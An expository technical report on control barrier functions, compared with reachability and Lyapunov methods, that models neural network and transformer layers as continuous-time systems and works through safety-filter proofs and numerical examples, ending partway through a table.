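# Control barrier functions for continuous-time models of neural network layers, compared with reachability and Lyapunov guarantees

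## Network layers as a system that changes over time

A control barrier function is a mathematical condition that keeps a system inside a region its designer considers safe. Control engineers developed the idea for machines such as cars, quadrotors and walking robots, where leaving the safe region might mean hitting an obstacle. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks, including large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In a language model, the system's state is a long list of numbers that changes, and the region to avoid might be the set of lists that lead to toxic text. Reachability analysis and Lyapunov functions, two other tools of control theory, address the same kind of problem by different means. All three apply to systems that change over time according to some rule, so the first step is to describe a network as such a system.

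### From layers to a differential equation

A deep neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by weights that the network learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and hands on the result. The list that the network holds at one point of this computation is its state, written z(k) at layer k. In the oldest designs each layer replaces the state outright. A residual network instead adds a correction to it:

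z(k+1) = z(k) + step × F(z(k))

Here F is the layer's own computation, which varies with k because each layer has its own weights, and the step is a small number. Carrying the old state forward makes very deep networks much easier to train, and designs with hundreds of layers depend on it.

The residual update is exactly one step of Euler's method from numerical analysis. If a quantity z changes at the rate dz/dt = F(z), Euler's method estimates its value a moment later by treating the rate as constant over that moment and adding rate times duration to the current value. For example, if dq/dt = −q + 2 and q starts at 0, the true value of q at time 1 is 1.264. Four Euler steps of length 1/4 give 1.37, ten steps give 1.30 and a hundred give 1.268. The four-step calculation is a four-layer residual network, and the network approaches the differential equation as the number of layers grows and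 the steps shrink.

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) used that limit as the model in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. In a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), the input is the starting state and a network gives the rate of change. A numerical solver computes the output, which is the state at a final time T. They replaced six residual blocks of a small image classifier with one such equation. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the neural ODE had an error of 0.42% with 0.22 million weights, compared with 0.41% and 0.60 million for the residual network. The design no longer fixes the number of layers, because how often the rate is evaluated depends on the solver.

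Whether a theorem is about a neural ODE or an ordinary residual network matters later in this report. In a neural ODE, the differential equation is the network, and only the solver's numerical error separates the two. An ordinary residual network has a finite number of layers, and the equation approximates it. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) examines whether trained layers change gradually enough for the approximation to be good. Today's language models are ordinary residual networks. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural ODEs scale less well because they need a solver.

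### A transformer as a set of interacting vectors

Most large language models are transformers, a type of residual network that works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) instead of a single one. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers that also encodes the token's position. Researchers call both the piece of text and its vector a "token". The state of a transformer is the collection of all token vectors at one layer. A 500-token prompt with 2,000 numbers per token has a state of a million numbers.

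Attention is the part of a layer in which tokens affect one another. For each token, the layer uses learned matrices to score how well every other token matches it. The layer converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one, transforms the other tokens' vectors with another learned matrix, and adds their weighted average to the token's vector. Real models run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Models that generate text usually also prevent each token from receiving anything from later tokens, so a change to one token can affect only that token and those after it.

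The feedforward part is a small network that acts on each token's vector separately, and every position in a given layer uses the same one. Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, compared tokens to particles in physics. In this comparison, attention is the force between particles, and the feedforward part is the motion each particle would have on its own. A transformer layer takes an Euler step for the first and then an Euler step for the second. A more accurate numerical method takes half a step of one motion, a full step of the other, and then the remaining half. Lu and colleagues built a transformer with that layout, and it beat the standard one with the same number of weights.

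Normalisation rescales each token's vector after these updates to keep the numbers from growing out of control. In the simplest version, every vector ends up with length one, so it lies on a sphere. If the model also stretches each coordinate by a learned factor, the sphere becomes an ellipsoid. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) treat the layer index as time and tokens as particles that attract one another on such a surface. The coordinates of a token confined to this surface stay bounded, so if the equations are smooth, its motion exists for all time.

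Some continuous models omit some of these parts. Geshkovski and colleagues leave the feedforward part out of their main analysis, and the equations in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) also omit normalisation. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) include the feedforward part because they wanted to control the model, not just study its long-run behaviour. A proof about any of these models covers only the parts that model includes.

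### The vocabulary of control

The remaining terms are easiest to see on a system with two numbers in place of a million:

p' = u  
q' = −q + 2p

The prime means rate of change. Loosely, p represents the first token of a prompt and q the last, each reduced to a single number. The state is the pair (p, q), for instance (1, 0).

The control input, written u here, is the quantity that someone outside the system can set at each moment. Work on neural networks uses the term in two ways. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe training as a control problem in which the weights are the input, because the designer chooses them. In most safety work on language models, the trained weights stay fixed and the input is an adjustment to the state while the model runs, such as the one Silvestre and colleagues apply to the first token.

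A system is control-affine if its rate of change has the form f + g × u, where the drift f and the matrix g may depend on the state but not on u. In the example, f is (0, −q + 2p) and g is (1, 0). A system with p' = u² is not control-affine. The form is useful because any bound on how fast a function of the state changes becomes a linear inequality in u, which takes little computation to solve even when u has thousands of components.

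We choose a function h of the state that is negative at unsafe states. The states with h ≥ 0 make up the safe set. In the example, if h = 1 − q, the safe set is every state with q ≤ 1. For a language model, h might be a toxicity threshold minus a classifier's toxicity score.

The Lie derivative of h along a vector field is the rate at which h changes as the state moves along that field. It equals the dot product of the gradient of h with the field. It is written L_f h along the drift and L_g h along the control direction, and the total rate of change of h is L_f h + L_g h × u. For h = 1 − q, L_f h = q − 2p and L_g h = 0. At the state (1, 0), h is therefore falling at a rate of 2, and no choice of u changes that rate at that instant because the input reaches q only through p. If we had picked h = 1 − p, L_g h would be −1 and the input would act on h directly.

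A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe with respect to a set when the set is forward invariant. If u is held at zero, the set q ≤ 1 is not forward invariant, because a trajectory starting from (p, q) = (1, 0) rises towards q = 2 and passes q = 1 at time 0.69. The smaller set with p ≤ 1/2 and q ≤ 1 is forward invariant under the same input, because p stays constant and the rate of change of q, −q + 2p, is zero or negative at q = 1.

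### Three meanings of time

The letter t has three meanings in this literature, and a guarantee means something different under each. The meaning can vary even within one paper. Chen and colleagues use t for depth when they classify images, and for the time of measurement when they model data recorded at irregular times, such as medical records.

Depth time runs through the layers of one forward pass, the single trip from input to output. *FI-ODE* (2022) proves forward invariance for neural ODEs in this sense, with t running from 0 to 1. In a language model, a pass starts from the token vectors of the text so far and ends with a final vector for the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. A depth-time guarantee therefore covers the choice of one token. It says that the state does not enter the region the classifier marks as toxic at any point between the first layer and the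 last. The middle layers produce no text, so invariance along the whole path matters to the reader because it secures the endpoint. The guarantee is also limited to what the equations describe. The model in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has no discrete layers, finite numerical precision, restriction of attention to earlier tokens or random sampling of the output. The paper describes its theorems as statements about the model and the toxicity score, not about a deployed system.

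Decoding time counts the tokens generated. After each pass the model appends the new token to the text and starts again from the first layer, so each step of decoding time contains a complete run of depth time. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) takes the text as the state and removes candidate tokens that would lower the text's score too far. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) takes the hidden vector at a chosen layer as the state and treats the difference between its values at successive tokens as a velocity.

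A decoding-time guarantee covers every partial text, as judged by the scoring function. This can be too strict. For example, a filter may stop Miyaoka and Inoue's sentence "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" at the insult. The guarantee can also be too lenient if the score is wrong, and Tran and colleagues make theirs conditional on the learned function capturing the property that people care about. Decoding also differs mathematically from depth time. One can imagine a network with twice the layers and half the step, but text cannot advance by half a token, so the small-step limit that justified the differential equation has no obvious counterpart in decoding.

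The theory was originally developed for systems that change in physical time, as measured by clocks. In *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) use neural ODEs to model physical motion and control vehicles. They guarantee that a trajectory avoids an obstacle at every moment, including between measurements. Language models also operate in physical time when they act as agents. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) define failure by outcomes in the world, such as a collision, or a bank balance that falls below the user's monthly cost of living. Each time step is one action, which may take many tokens to write. This kind of guarantee is the closest to what people usually mean by safety, but it needs a model of how the world responds, which is harder to obtain than the equations of a network whose weights are available. It also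 changes which behaviour counts as safe, because a chatbot's refusal to answer is harmless text, but a driving agent that refuses to steer may hit something.

Safety under one meaning of time does not imply safety under the next. A model could pick each token from a state the classifier accepts and still write a harmful paragraph, and an agent could send a polite message that empties an account.

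### The question the three methods share

Whatever t stands for, the question is whether the state will stay out of the unsafe region from a given starting point. Ames and colleagues trace this notion of safety to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 for computer programs. Informally, safety requires that bad things never happen, while liveness requires that good things eventually happen.

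Whether a state is safe depends on what we assume about the input. In the two-variable example, if we start from (1, 0) and hold u at zero, q crosses into the unsafe region at time 0.69. If we hold u at −1, q peaks at about 0.61 at that same time and then falls, so it stays out of the unsafe region. Pandya and colleagues generalize the second case by looking for the largest set of states from which *some* way of choosing the input avoids failure for all future time.

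Control barrier functions set a condition on the rate of change of h at each state, which avoids computing trajectories. Reachability analysis determines which states the system can reach, or from which states it can be forced into failure. A Lyapunov function decreases along every trajectory, so a trajectory that starts below some level of the function stays below it. If all the states below that level are safe, the trajectory is safe too.

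## The control barrier condition and the filter built from it

The condition that defines a control barrier function developed from a theorem about when the solutions of a differential equation stay in a closed set. Mitio Nagumo presented the theorem in May 1942, and Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated the German original into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*.

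### Nagumo's condition on the boundary

Nagumo compared the system's velocity at each point with the room that the set leaves for it. A solution can stay in the set if, from every point, the set contains points just ahead in almost exactly the direction and at the distance that the velocity prescribes. Inside the set there is room in every direction, so the condition matters only on the boundary, where the velocity must not point outwards. If the safe set is h ≥ 0 and the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary, this becomes

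h' ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

In the two-variable example with u = 0, the condition fails exactly where p > 1/2, which is why the smaller set with p ≤ 1/2 was forward invariant.

The condition needs two supporting assumptions. One is that the right-hand side is Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two nearby states differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. This gives each starting state a single solution. Without it, Nagumo's basic theorem guarantees only that *some* solution stays in the set. For example, the equation x' = −√|x| with safe set x ≥ 0 meets the boundary condition because the velocity at 0 is zero. One solution starting at 0 stays there forever, but x = −t²/4 also solves the equation from the same start and leaves the set immediately.

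The other assumption is that the gradient of h is non-zero on the boundary. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, show why it is needed with the example h = x³ and x' = −1. The rate of change of h is −3x², which is zero at the boundary x = 0, so the condition appears to hold there, but the state still crosses the boundary at speed 1.

### Why the condition reaches inside the set

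Nagumo's result returned to engineering through barrier certificates, which Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, used to prove systems safe without computing reachable sets. They look for a function B that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and not increasing wherever B = 0. No trajectory from a starting state can then reach an unsafe one. With B = −h this is Nagumo's condition again. (Their theorem omits the non-zero gradient, and the cubic example defeats it as printed.)

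Finding B is the hard part. The average of two valid certificates need not be valid, because the two functions are zero in different places, so the standard methods of convex optimization don't apply. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a stricter condition, which requires that B not increase anywhere. Averages of certificates that meet this condition are valid, and a computer can search for polynomial ones efficiently. A later paper, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, extends the method to random systems, where it bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe region.

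Certificates check a system whose behaviour is already fixed. Both versions are awkward for someone who still has to choose the input. The boundary version puts no limit on the input until the state touches the boundary, where the controller has to switch abruptly. Ames, Xu and colleagues note that such controllers are discontinuous and may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth (*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, 2016).

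The stricter version has the opposite fault, because it forbids h to fall even when the state is far from danger. One example in the 2016 paper is a cruise control that must keep a distance of at least 1.8 seconds times the car's speed, so h = distance − 1.8 × speed. In one simulation, the car starts at 18 metres per second, 150 metres behind a car doing 10. The gap is closing at 8 metres per second, so keeping h from falling would require braking hard, at about 4.4 metres per second squared, despite the 150 metres of clear road ahead.

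Ames, Xu and colleagues instead allow h to fall at a rate that depends on how much of it is left:

h' ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a class K function, so it is strictly increasing and zero at zero. Far inside the set, α(h) is large and the inequality hardly restricts anything. On the boundary, the inequality reduces to h' ≥ 0, which is Nagumo's condition. The usual choice is α(h) = γh, where γ > 0 is the gain. With a gain of 0.1, the car in the simulation could still accelerate at about 2 metres per second squared.

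### The definition and the proof

For a control-affine system, h is a control barrier function (CBF) if there is a class K function α, extended to negative numbers, such that at every state in a region containing the safe set some allowed input u achieves

L_f h + L_g h × u ≥ −α(h)

The definition asks only that a suitable input exists. Any Lipschitz controller that always picks one keeps the state safe.

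The proof is short. Suppose a controller satisfies the inequality on the safe set and some space around it, and suppose that the controller, f and g are all Lipschitz, so that each start has one trajectory. With α(h) = γh, along that trajectory

d/dt (e^(γt) h) = e^(γt) (h' + γh) ≥ 0

The quantity in brackets on the left never falls, so h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−γt). If h starts at zero or above, it stays there.

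For other choices of α, the comparison lemma shows that h stays at or above the solution w of the one-variable equation w' = −α(w) with the same starting value. Since α(0) = 0, w stops changing at zero and cannot cross it, so h stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. Nagumo's 1942 paper already contains a theorem of this kind, which compares a large system with a single equation.

The non-zero gradient matters if the inequality holds only inside the set. A trajectory on the boundary could then leave the set, and the inequality would not constrain it outside, so the proof has to rely on Nagumo's theorem. In the cubic example, h' = −α(h) holds for x > 0 with α(s) = 3s^(2/3), a valid class K function, but the state still leaves the set. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues point out that the 2016 proof relied on a non-zero gradient without stating this assumption. Konda and colleagues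 avoid the assumption by requiring the inequality over the whole domain.

If the safe set is closed and bounded, a designer loses nothing by insisting on such an inequality. Ames, Xu and colleagues prove that a suitable α exists whenever some controller keeps such a set forward invariant. For each r, they take the fastest rate at which h falls among states with h between 0 and r, then choose α to be a class K function that lies above those values.

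This can fail for unbounded sets, and they give an example with h' = 1 + x₁h, where x₁ is a state variable. The set is invariant because h' = 1 on the boundary. However, at any fixed positive h, a sufficiently negative x₁ makes h fall arbitrarily fast, so no function of h alone can bound the rate of decrease.

### The filter

Most systems already have a controller that does something useful, such as holding a cruising speed. A safety filter takes the input k that this controller proposes and replaces it with the nearest input that meets the CBF condition:

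minimize ½‖u − k‖² subject to L_f h + L_g h × u ≥ −α(h)

This is a quadratic program, the minimization of a quadratic function under linear inequalities. With one inequality and no limits on u, we can solve it by hand. Let

a = L_f h + L_g h × k + α(h)

which measures by how much the proposal meets the condition. If a is zero or positive, the filter passes k through unchanged. If a is negative, the correction must raise L_g h × u by −a. Any part of the correction at right angles to L_g h would add length without helping, so the shortest correction points along L_g h:

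u = k + max(0, −a) × (L_g h)ᵀ / ‖L_g h‖²

The superscript T turns the row vector L_g h into a column vector, the same shape as u. Once the Lie derivatives are known, evaluating the formula takes little more than two dot products.

Consider the one-variable system x' = x + u with safe set x ≤ 1. Left alone, x grows exponentially. With h = 1 − x, the rate of change of h is −x − u, and the CBF condition becomes

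u ≤ γ(1 − x) − x

Suppose x = 0.8 and the proposed input is 0. With gain 1 the condition is u ≤ −0.6, so the filter replaces 0 with −0.6. With gain 5 it is u ≤ 0.2, and the filter changes nothing.

The gain determines how early the filter acts. If the proposal stays at 0, a filter with gain 1 starts to act at x = 0.5, and one with gain 5 starts at x = 0.83. Starting from 0.8, the state after one unit of time is 0.93 with gain 1, 0.999 with gain 5, and 2.17 without a filter. Both filters keep x below 1 forever, so the choice between them depends on factors the proof leaves out, such as disturbances and slow updates.

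### Coming back from outside, and model error

Because α is negative for negative h, the inequality also requires h to rise in unsafe states. At x = 1.2 with gain 1, the condition is u ≤ −1.4, which makes x fall at a rate of at least 0.2. Ames, Xu and colleagues prove that trajectories starting near the safe set converge to it, by showing that the function equal to zero in the set and −h outside it is a Lyapunov function. Their theorem requires the inequality to hold on an open region around the set. It also requires either that the set be closed and bounded or that trajectories exist for all time.

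With α(h) = γh, the return to the safe set takes infinite time, because h shrinks towards zero like e^(−γt). An α that is steeper near zero returns the state in finite time. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) uses a recovery term γ|h|^ρ. With ρ = 1/2 and γ = 1, a state at x = 1.2 would return to the safe set within 0.9 units of time.

Because of this attraction, the guarantee weakens gradually as model error grows. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens when the true dynamics differ from the designer's model. Suppose the true system is x' = x + u + d, where d is an unknown disturbance of size at most 0.1, and the filter ignores d. The proof then gives only h' ≥ −γh − 0.1. The state can leave the safe set, but h cannot fall below −0.1/γ, so x stays below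 1.1 when γ = 1 and below 1.02 when γ = 5.

If even a small violation is unacceptable, the designer can add a margin and require the model to satisfy h' ≥ −γh + 0.1. At x = 0.8 with gain 1, this changes the limit on u from −0.6 to −0.7. The method in the 2026 paper estimates unknown parameters while the system runs, and its margins are largest at the beginning, when the estimates are worst. Larger margins require stronger inputs, and the method relies on the assumption that its quadratic program always has a solution.

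### When the allowed inputs are too weak

That assumption is the weak point of many CBF results. Suppose the input in x' = x + u is limited to values between −0.5 and 0.5. At x = 0.8, even the strongest braking, u = −0.5, leaves x rising at a rate of 0.3, so the state will cross 1 under any allowed input. With gain 1, the condition at this point requires u ≤ −0.6, which no allowed input satisfies. With gain 5, it requires only u ≤ 0.2, and the filter continues to find allowed inputs until x reaches about 0.92.

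No choice of gain fixes this, because h = 1 − x is not a valid CBF under the input limit. A CBF requires an allowed input that satisfies the condition at every state, so a function that qualifies with unlimited inputs may not qualify once limits apply. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also warns about combining known barrier functions with input limits. Shrinking the safe set solves the problem. With u ≥ −0.5, the input can hold x still only up to x = 0.5, and h = 0.5 − x is a valid CBF for any gain.

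Ames, Xu and colleagues had to make this kind of repair when their first cruise-control filter kept the car far enough from the one ahead but exceeded comfortable limits on acceleration. They designed new barriers that account for limited braking. In their lane-keeping example, the car must stay within 0.9 metres of the lane's centre. If its sideways acceleration can't exceed 1 metre per second squared, a car drifting outwards at 1 metre per second needs half a metre to stop drifting. The new barrier subtracts that half metre, so at that speed the car counts as safe only within 0.4 metres of the centre.

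For larger systems, such sets are hard to find by hand. Ames and colleagues describe one method in the 2019 survey. It starts from a backup controller, such as full braking, and counts a state as safe if the backup would keep the system safe from then on. In the one-variable example, the backup u = −0.5 gives exactly x ≤ 0.5. The quality of the set depends on the backup, and computing the set requires simulating trajectories, which barrier functions were supposed to avoid. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds on this method and describes verifying that a function is a CBF as "notoriously challenging", especially for nonlinear systems with tight input limits.

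Checking whether a suitable input exists only at the current state is much easier. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test for one barrier condition when each component of u has its own upper and lower limit. The test sets every component to the limit that makes the rate of change of h largest. If the condition still fails, no allowed input satisfies it. When a suitable input exists, the paper's algorithm finds the one nearest the desired input in a number of steps known in advance. If the simple formula would push some components past their limits, the algorithm fixes those at the limit and shares the remaining correction among the others.

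On 2,560 random problems, the main version of the algorithm solved all 1,920 that had a solution and correctly identified the 640 that had none. A general-purpose solver failed on seven solvable problems, all of them close to the limit of what the inputs could achieve. Such failures matter because an operator who gets no answer needs to know whether the actuators are too weak or the solver made a numerical error.

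Autenrieb and colleagues state that passing the test now does not guarantee passing it later, as the one-variable example shows with gain 5. Passing also does not ensure safety between updates. If the filter in that example updates only every quarter of a unit of time, with gain 5 it accepts u = 0 at x = 0.8, and x reaches 1.03 before the next update.

### Letting the filter choose the gain

A filter with too low a gain may demand the impossible at states that are in no immediate danger. Practitioners often get around this by letting the quadratic program adjust the gain as it runs. Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, work out the theory. Their condition is

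L_f h + L_g h × u ≥ −ω α(h)

where the filter picks the multiplier ω together with u. It pays a penalty, with weight p, for raising ω above a preferred value. The solution is again an explicit formula. It is the one for the ordinary filter, except that the denominator becomes ‖L_g h‖² + α(h)²/p.

At x = 0.8, with gain 1, a preferred multiplier of 1 and p = 0.1, the filter chooses u = −0.43 and ω = 1.86 instead of u = −0.6. The small penalty on changing the multiplier allows a gentler correction by letting the state approach the boundary faster. On the boundary, α(h) = 0, so changing ω cannot relax the condition there.

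This makes h easier to check. Ong and colleagues show that, with unlimited inputs, h is valid if L_f h is positive at every boundary state where L_g h = 0, so there is no need to search for α. The method also covers the unbounded set with h' = 1 + x₁h, because ω can depend on the whole state, not only on h. They prove that the filter then has a solution everywhere in the safe set, that the resulting controller is Lipschitz, and that the set is forward invariant.

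The proof does not extend to limited inputs. According to Ong and colleagues, earlier work with input limits had shown that the program has a solution at every interior point, but had not settled the boundary. The one-variable example shows why the boundary is difficult. With u limited to ±0.5, a large enough ω makes the program solvable at every x below 1. At x = 1 the condition is u ≤ −1 for every ω, and no allowed input meets it. The ordinary filter with gain 1 would have stopped with an error at x = 0.75, and the adjustable gain only moves that failure to the edge of the safe set. With limited inputs, it is still necessary to find a smaller set that the allowed inputs can keep the state inside.

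### Conflicting conditions and inputs with no effect

Two barrier conditions can each be satisfiable alone but not together. For example, two quantities might share one input u, with x' = x + u and y' = y − u, and both must stay at or below 1. At x = y = 0.8, a gain of 1 requires u ≤ −0.6 for the first and u ≥ 0.6 for the second. A gain of 5 allows u between −0.2 and 0.2, but only temporarily. The sum x + y grows exponentially whatever u is and passes 2 after about 0.22 units of time, so at least one quantity must exceed 1.

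*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) uses Farkas' lemma to state exactly when two such conditions are compatible. If neither L_g h is zero and inputs are unlimited, the conditions can conflict only if the two L_g h vectors point in exactly opposite directions. This is bound to happen eventually with a single input, but would be a coincidence with thousands. When the directions are nearly opposite, satisfying both conditions can still require very large inputs.

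When safety and performance conflict, the designer can decide in advance which one to relax. Ames, Xu and colleagues let their cruise control miss its target speed at a penalty, but keep the distance condition strict. The designer has no such choice when two safety conditions conflict.

Finally, the filter can fail where L_g h = 0, because its formula divides by ‖L_g h‖². At such points the input has no immediate effect on h, and the condition holds only if the drift already satisfies it. A higher gain sometimes helps. However, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) proves that, for linear systems with unlimited inputs that have to stay outside an ellipsoid, if the condition cannot be met throughout the safe set with one positive gain, it cannot be met with any other.

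The reason is easiest to see when the ellipsoid's centre is an equilibrium. Moving the state along a straight line out from the centre then doesn't change the sign of the drift's effect on h or whether L_g h is zero. If the barrier condition fails anywhere on that line, it also fails where the line crosses the boundary, where α(h) = 0 and the gain makes no difference. In the two-variable example, L_g h is zero at every state, so this filter cannot help.

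## Second-order barriers, for inputs that act indirectly

In the two-variable example, the input affects q only through p. Mechanical systems behave the same way when the safety limit is on position, because a motor's force changes speed immediately and position only later. The barrier condition can still work in such cases if we take one more derivative.

### Counting derivatives

The relative degree of h is the number of times we must differentiate h along the dynamics before the input appears. For h = 1 − q,

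h' = q − 2p  
h'' = −q + 2p − 2u

The input first appears in the second derivative of h, so the relative degree is two. In Lie derivative notation, L_g h = 0 and L_g L_f h = −2, where L_g L_f h is the rate at which L_f h changes along the control direction.

The relative degree depends on h as well as on the system. The cruise control example in the previous section used h = distance − 1.8 × speed. Because h includes speed, the car's acceleration appears in its first derivative. Xiao and Belta (2022), in *High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, require only that the distance to the car ahead stay above a constant, which makes the relative degree two.

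When L_g h = 0 everywhere, the first-order condition shrinks to

L_f h + α(h) ≥ 0

This inequality doesn't contain u, so whether a state passes depends only on the system's natural dynamics, as Gessow, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions*. With α(h) = 2h, the condition in the example is 2 − q − 2p ≥ 0. The left side is 0.5 at the state (0.5, 0.5), so a filter would accept any input there. At (1, 0.5) it is −0.5, so the filter would reject every input.

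### A second barrier built from the first

The way out is to treat the left-hand side of that inequality as a new barrier function:

h1 = L_f h + α1(h)

Since the first derivative of h contains no input, h1 depends only on the state. Its own derivative does contain the input, so we can impose the usual condition on it, with a second class K function α2:

L_f h1 + L_g h1 × u ≥ −α2(h1)

If there is always an input that achieves this, h is a second-order CBF. The inequality is still linear in u, so the filter formula from the previous section applies with h1 in place of h.

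By the theorem, the set of states with both h ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ 0 is forward invariant if a Lipschitz controller satisfies the condition on a neighborhood of the set. The proof uses the comparison lemma twice. Along a trajectory, h1' ≥ −α2(h1), so if h1 starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative. By the definition of h1, this means h' ≥ −α1(h), which is the ordinary barrier condition on h. So h also stays nonnegative if it starts that way.

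If both class K functions are linear with the same gain γ, the argument gives an explicit bound. The first step yields h1(t) ≥ h1(0) e^(−γt). Since h' + γh = h1, the quantity e^(γt) h then grows at a rate of at least h1(0), and therefore

h(t) ≥ (h(0) + h1(0) × t) × e^(−γt)

Both starting values matter. If h1(0) is negative, the bracket eventually becomes negative, and the bound no longer rules out a violation.

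Xiao and Belta assume that trajectories exist for all time. *High-order Barrier Functions* (Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas, 2021) drops this assumption. It uses a theorem by Brezis, related to Nagumo's theorem, to show that the state stays in the set for as long as its trajectory exists.

### Exponential and high-order barriers

Nguyen and Sreenath introduced the linear version in 2016 under the name exponential CBF. They arrived at it from classical control theory, as Ames and colleagues explain in their survey. For relative degree two, the designer picks two numbers and requires

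h'' ≥ −k1 × h − k2 × h'

If this held with equality, h would follow a linear equation whose behaviour depends on the roots of λ² + k2 λ + k1 = 0, which engineers have standard methods for placing. Roots with negative real parts are enough to make h settle at zero. Safety also requires the roots to be real, because h must not pass below zero on the way. For example, with k1 = 5 and k2 = 2 the roots are complex. Starting from h = 1 and h' = −1, h follows e^(−t) cos 2t, which settles at zero but first becomes negative at t ≈ 0.79.

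Real negative roots −γ1 and −γ2 correspond to α1(h) = γ1 h and α2(h1) = γ2 h1, with k1 = γ1γ2 and k2 = γ1 + γ2. Swapping the two gains changes h1 but leaves the condition on u unchanged. For example, gains of 2 and 5 give the same filter in either order, but the invariant set is larger with γ1 = 5 and γ2 = 2.

Exponential CBFs also cover relative degrees above two, by repeating the step from h to h1 as often as needed. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, generalized them to high-order CBFs, which allow any suitably differentiable class K functions. The exponential CBF is the special case where all these functions are linear. Xiao and colleagues later applied high-order CBFs to neural ODEs.

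The shape of α1 determines where the filter is strict. In the car-following limit, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, α1(h) = h lets a car with 20 metres to spare close the gap at up to 20 metres per second, and a car with half a metre to spare at up to 0.5. With α1(h) = h², the limits are 400 and 0.25, so the quadratic function hardly restricts a distant car but is stricter than the linear one with a close car. Xiao and Belta compared square-root, linear and quadratic functions in cruise-control simulations and found that the results depended heavily on the choice.

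### The two-variable example

With both gains equal to 2, the second barrier is

h1 = (q − 2p) + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q − 2p

Its rate of change is q − 2p − 2u. Requiring this to be at least −2h1 gives the filter

u ≤ 2 − q/2 − 3p

At (p, q) = (0.8, 0.3), h is 0.7 and h1 is 0.1, so the theorem applies, and the filter requires u ≤ −0.55 there. If the proposed input is always zero, q would pass 1 at time 0.77 without the filter. With the filter, h equals (0.7 + 0.1t) e^(−2t), which never reaches zero. The state approaches (0.5, 1), where zero input keeps q at 1.

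The state (1, 0.5) is also safe at present, since q is well below 1. However, h1 = −0.5, so the theorem doesn't cover it. We can still apply the filter there, because α2 extends to negative numbers, and the filter requires u ≤ −1.25. If the proposed input is again zero, h follows 0.5(1 − t) e^(−2t). Although the filter has a solution throughout this run, h reaches zero at time 1 and q crosses its limit, peaking at about 1.012 at time 1.5.

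This violation does not contradict the proof by Tan and colleagues that trajectories starting near a closed and bounded certified set converge to it. In this run h1 rises steadily towards zero, so the state moves towards the certified set, but it leaves the safe set on the way. For a first-order CBF the two sets are the same, so a state that starts safe is already in the certified set and stays there.

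The failure at (1, 0.5) comes from the choice of gains. Holding u at −1 from there keeps q below 0.89, so the state can still be kept safe. A starting state is certified only if the first gain is at least −h'/h, the rate at which h is falling relative to its size. At (1, 0.5) this is 1.5/0.5 = 3. With both gains equal to 3, h1 is exactly zero there, and the filter requires u ≤ −1.5. Closer to the limit, at (1, 0.9), the first gain must be at least 11, and if both gains are 11 the filter requires u ≤ −5.5. Xiao and Belta note that no gain works for a state exactly on the boundary with h already falling. The second-order theorem therefore certifies only part of the safe set, and that part changes with the gains.

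### Limits on the input

The relative degree identifies the derivative in which the input appears. As *Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (2026) stresses, it does not guarantee that an allowed input can satisfy the condition. Suppose u is limited to values between −1 and 1 in the two-variable example. On the boundary h1 = 0, q equals 2 − 2p. The strongest braking, u = −1, then changes h1 at the rate

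q − 2p + 2 = 4 − 4p

This is zero or positive only if p ≤ 1. Beyond that point, no allowed input can hold the boundary.

At the boundary state (1.5, −1), the filter requires u ≤ −2, which is not allowed. Under full braking, h1 becomes negative, but q peaks at only 0.80, so the state was safe even though the certificate was lost. At (2, −2), also on the boundary, q reaches 1.23 even under full braking. The certificate does not distinguish these two cases, whereas reachability analysis can compute exactly which states are safe.

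One repair is to add p ≤ 1 as a second safety condition. It has relative degree one, and its barrier condition is another upper limit on u, so it can't conflict with the first. At every state with h ≥ 0, h1 ≥ 0 and p ≤ 1, the input u = −1 satisfies both limits, so this smaller set is invariant under the limited input.

Changing the gain is another option. The table shows the effect of the first gain when u must stay between −1 and 1.

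| First gain | h1 | Largest certified p when q = 0.5 | Where full braking can hold h1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 2p | 0.5 | everywhere |
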